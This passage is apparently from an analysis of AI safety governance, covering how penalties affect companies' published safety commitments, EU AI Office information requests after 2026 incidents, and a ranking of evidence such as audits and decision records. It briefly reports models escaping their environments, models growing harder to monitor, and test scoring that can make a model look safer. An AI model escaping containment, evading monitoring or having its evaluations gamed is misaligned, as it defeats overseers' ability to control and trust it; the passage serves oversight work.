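Careful companies may also respond to penalties by promising less than they do. Suppose only 60 of the 100 companies with the practice still write it down, and 30 companies without it do too. A company whose text matches would then have a 67 percent chance of having the practice, which is lower than the 75 percent above but higher than the 60 percent without penalties. A gap would be weaker evidence than before that a company lacks the practice, because 40 companies that have it would not write it down.

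So far there is no clear sign that companies rushed to weaken their commitments when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In Zhu's sample, changes that weakened or removed a commitment made up 78 percent of the traced changes in three revisions before that date and 72 percent in five revisions after it. Eight revisions are too few to rule out such a rush. Companies may also have started weakening their commitments before the bill became law.

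European penalties can be much larger. A fine of 3 percent would be €300 million for a company with annual sales of €10 billion. A Commission spokesperson also raised the possibility of a recall in extreme cases when a journalist asked about the incidents on 11 September, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Measure 1.2 requires a signatory to carry out its Safety and Security Framework, so breaking the framework can count against the signatory.

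But outsiders usually can't read that framework in full, so European penalties mainly make the confidential text more reliable. They make the public text more reliable only where it contains the same promises.

### What the AI Office can find out

The AI Office can go beyond the text in ways that outside analysts cannot. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, which can show whether a company ran a promised test and what happened next. Its own evaluations under Article 92 can show whether a safeguard works now, but not whether the company tested it before release, so the Office may need both. As Martino Lena notes, the Office can request corrective measures under Article 93 if it finds a problem.

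In the Office's first formal requests, on 24 August 2026, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the subjects to Euractiv:

- how companies stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
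- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

A company might write "We consider recommendations from outside experts" in its public policy. The AI Office can ask which recommendations the company received and what it changed. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

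Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv gives the same number for questions about copyright, but the safety questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. A company's absence from the first round therefore does not show that the Office was satisfied with it.

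The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic became more specific after the summer's incidents. This is the sequence so far:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted by Foo (2026) |
| October | The Commission sent both companies formal requests about the incidents |
| November | The Commission asked for more detail, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed |
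| Early December | The Commission was assessing the replies while preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January |

The early briefings count modestly in the companies' favour, because Commitment 9 requires signatories to report serious incidents, but they don't show that the companies reported everything. One of the November questions was how many incidents there had been, so the Commission apparently wasn't sure it had the full list.

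The companies had also handed over documents voluntarily before the October requests, but the AI Office judged them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews). If documents the companies selected for the regulator were not enough, an analyst with only the public versions should be modest about what those show. Virkkunen told the Commission's scientific advisers on 9 October that the first round of requests had also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A public framework will rarely contain enough technical detail to settle that.

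According to Uuk, the Commission asked in November where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers can show whether a framework affects what a company does. A company whose policy promises to learn from incidents should be able to point to a dated change.

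Bloomberg reported formal investigations, citing people familiar with the matter. The Commission says publicly that it has "only sent requests for information", according to Stanciuc. Neither company has therefore been found in breach. An incident alone doesn't prove a breach, because an escape can happen even when a company follows a reasonable procedure. A company that ignores its procedure can also avoid an incident by luck.

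The AI Office also has a limited view, because much of its information comes from the companies. Three civil society groups argue in an open letter, also summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about things such as computing power and evaluation results.

Some choices are also hard to spot even in honest answers. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused dangerous requests during tests of what it could do. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, assuming the model was able to help but unwilling. This is cautious because it makes the model look more dangerous. A company that counted refusals as failures could make the model look much safer on the same test. Both companies could truthfully tell the Office that they had tested the model, so the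 Office has to know to ask how they scored the test.

The Office can also get evidence from people outside management. According to Mätzler, it has opened a tool for whistleblowers, another for complaints, and a channel through which companies that build on a model can report problems. An employee can report that a test never took place, which reading the policy would not reveal.

### Evidence that would connect text to conduct

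Four kinds of evidence could show whether a company ran the biological test it promised. This is one reasonable ranking, from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Outside audit of adherence** | An independent person checked the records and found that the test took place as promised | Worth little if the auditor has a narrow task or depends on the company for income | The company; others if it shares the report |
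| **2. Dated decision records** | Who saw the results before release, what they decided and why | The company writes them and may leave out doubts | The AI Office, on request |
| **3. Model Report** | The methods, results and samples of the model's outputs | The company writes it to justify a decision to go ahead | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| **4. Incident records** | Which safeguards failed in a real case, and how the company responded | They cover only failures that someone noticed | The AI Office; the public sees some |

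An audit comes first because it is the only one of the four that someone outside the company produces. It can provide strong evidence even when the match provides almost none. Of the 175 imagined companies that wrote the sentence under legal pressure, 90 have the practice. Suppose an auditor passes 80 percent of the companies with the practice and wrongly passes 20 percent of those without it. Then 72 companies with the practice and 17 without it pass, so a company that passes has an 81 percent chance of having the practice, up from 51 percent before the audit.

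But an audit has to cover the right question. Anthropic's roughly annual review checks whether the company followed its procedures, so it can show that a test took place but not that the test was good.

Decision records rank above Model Reports because of when people write them. Notes from a meeting before release can show that someone raised a problem and whether the company delayed the model or released it anyway. A Model Report contains more technical detail, so it is better evidence of a test's quality, and someone mainly interested in that could reasonably rank it above decision records.

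Incident records come last because they are better evidence of failure than of success. A serious incident can show that a developer broke a commitment more convincingly than any report could. But a year without recorded incidents might mean that the safeguards work, that nobody attacked them, or that incidents happened and nobody noticed.

Outside analysts will rarely have the first two kinds of evidence, but they can check some conduct themselves. For example, they can compare the dates of Anthropic's Risk Reports with the schedule it promised, or check whether a company published evaluation results when it released a model, which xAI failed to do with Grok 4. These checks take little effort, and a company that misses its public deadlines deserves less trust on promises that outsiders can't check. Meeting the deadlines is weaker evidence about those other promises, because a company has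 more reason to keep a promise when outsiders can check it.

A crosswalk can record all this in a separate column for practice, next to the grade for the text. Four entries would probably be enough: "not checked", "stated by the company", "records seen" and "confirmed by an outsider", each with a date and the model's name. Most cells would be marked "not checked" at first.
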